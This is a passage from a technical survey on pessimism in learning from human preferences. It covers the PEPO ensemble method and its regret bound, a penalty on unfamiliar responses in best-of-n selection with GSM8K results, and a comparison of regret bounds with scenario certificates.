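PEPO samples from π_out without computing its normalizing constant, which would require a sum over all responses. It draws a response from one member and accepts it with a probability that is lower when another member assigns it a lower probability. Sampling takes longer when the members disagree. A faster version combines the members one token at a time, but it only approximates π_out.

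Barla and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − β, the regularized regret relative to any policy π\* is at most of order

√(C\* e^R |X| |A|² ln(1/β) / m),

ignoring further logarithmic factors and powers of R. Here |X| and |A| are the numbers of prompts and responses, and R is the range of the true reward. The coefficient C\* is the average over prompts of Σ_y π\*(y | x)² / π_data(y | x), where π_data is the distribution that produced the recorded responses. If π\* always gives a response that π_data gives 5% of the time, C\* is 20. If the response can never appear in the data, C\* is infinite. They also prove a 1/(ηm) bound under a stronger coverage condition. Earlier DPO variants with comparable guarantees required knowledge of π_data, which developers lack when another company's model wrote the responses.

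The theorem uses K = ⌈3.5 ln(|X| |A|²/β)⌉ members. This is about the number needed if each member independently has at least a 25% chance of not overrating a given response, since all K then overrate it with probability at most 0.75ᴷ. For one prompt and ten responses, K is 27 at β = 0.05. The scenario argument in the previous section needed about 194 models for ten responses. That argument concerns the chance that one more model will score below all the others on some response, whereas PEPO's concerns the chance that independent estimates will all overrate the same fixed reward. Training the members on disjoint data makes their estimation errors independent, but using different random seeds does not. Disjoint data do not remove a bias shared by all the annotators, which the theorem rules out by assuming that the reward behind the labels is the true one.

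The theorem's requirements are impractical for language models. With 100-token responses and a vocabulary of 50,000, K would be about 7,600, and the required number of comparisons would exceed |A|², or about 10⁹⁴⁰. The experiments used far fewer members, typically two or three, and mostly tested the token-level version. The models had 7 to 34 billion parameters and were trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset with responses from many language models. Ordinary DPO improved for a few epochs and then declined, while PEPO remained stable once K was large enough. PEPO's best win rate against the initial model was 76.1% for Llama 8B and 87.2% for Mistral 7B, compared with 70.7% and 82.8% for the stronger of two pessimistic alternatives. For the Zephyr and Mistral models, larger ensembles did worse because each member had less data. These results are good evidence for the method, but the theorem does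 not explain why two or three members are enough.

### Penalizing unfamiliar responses in best-of-n selection

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, apply pessimism to best-of-n selection. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses. The prediction error α(y) tends to be larger on unfamiliar responses, so they select the response with the highest r̂(y) − cα(y), where r̂ is the learned reward and c sets the penalty's strength.

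Their theorem assumes that responses are independent random vectors and the true reward is linear. Under further conditions on the learned reward, the response distribution and the predictor, the expected advantage over ordinary best-of-n selection grows at least in proportion to √(ln n). As n grows, the shortfall from the best of the n candidates goes to zero as a fraction of that candidate's expected reward.

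In a simple example, each response has two independent standard Gaussian features, y₁ and y₂. The true reward is y₁, but the learned reward is y₁ + y₂. For large n, the highest true reward among n responses is about √(2 ln n). Choosing the response with the highest learned reward achieves only about 71% of that. Subtracting a multiple of y₂² from the learned reward keeps y₂ small without limiting y₁, and the fraction approaches 100% as n grows. But the penalty must apply to y₂ and not y₁. If high-quality responses are also unusual, the penalty may rule them out too. Yu and colleagues describe their assumptions as somewhat strong and the theorem as a proof of concept.

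In the experiments, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters wrote up to 512 answers per question, and the true reward was whether the selected answer was correct. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at n = 512:

| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
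| Penalty alone | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |
| Reward model with penalty | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |

The penalty helped on all three tasks, including the two it was not trained on, but on those two, ignoring the reward model completely worked best. Much of the benefit there came from choosing typical answers, which would be less useful with a better reward model. The choice of features also mattered. In a separate comparison on GSM8K at n = 512, predicting a random network's features gave at most 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for predicting the reward model's features.

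### Regret bounds and scenario certificates

| Method | What the proof guarantees | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Return-level scenario program | Expected score reaches t under all but a fraction ε of rewards | Independent draws from a correct posterior; exact solution |
| Confidence set (Zhu and colleagues) | Low regret against a well-covered policy | Linear reward in known features; Bradley–Terry choices |
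| PEPO (Barla and colleagues) | Low regularized regret against a well-covered policy | Finite lists of prompts and responses; Bradley–Terry choices |
| Cautious best-of-n (Yu and colleagues) | Higher expected true reward than ordinary best-of-n | Linear true reward; a predictor that flags the right errors |

A scenario certificate gives a number t that a developer can check before deployment, but a policy with a valid t can still be far worse than another policy that the data support. A regret bound only compares a policy with others, so a policy with low regret can still be poor if every well-covered policy is poor. Confidence-set pessimism can provide both kinds of guarantee, because L(π̂) is a lower limit on the true return whenever the set contains the true weights. With hundreds of features, however, that limit may be too low to be useful.

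The scenario program relies on the prior wherever the data contain no comparisons, so an overconfident prior makes t too high. A regret bound instead becomes very large when the data don't cover the comparison policy. Developers can't measure how well the data cover the best policy, because they don't know what that policy is, but in the linear model they can calculate the bound for a specific alternative, such as the model they already deploy.

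The probabilities also refer to different things. The guarantees of Zhu and colleagues and of Barla and colleagues hold for each possible true reward in their models, with probability taken over the comparisons. A scenario certificate concerns a distribution of rewards, and can fail often when the true reward is a rare one. The robot, for example, crosses lava because none of its ten sampled rewards penalizes doing so. If the data did not rule out a heavy lava penalty, a valid confidence set would include it, and the robot would take the detour even if lava were very unlikely.
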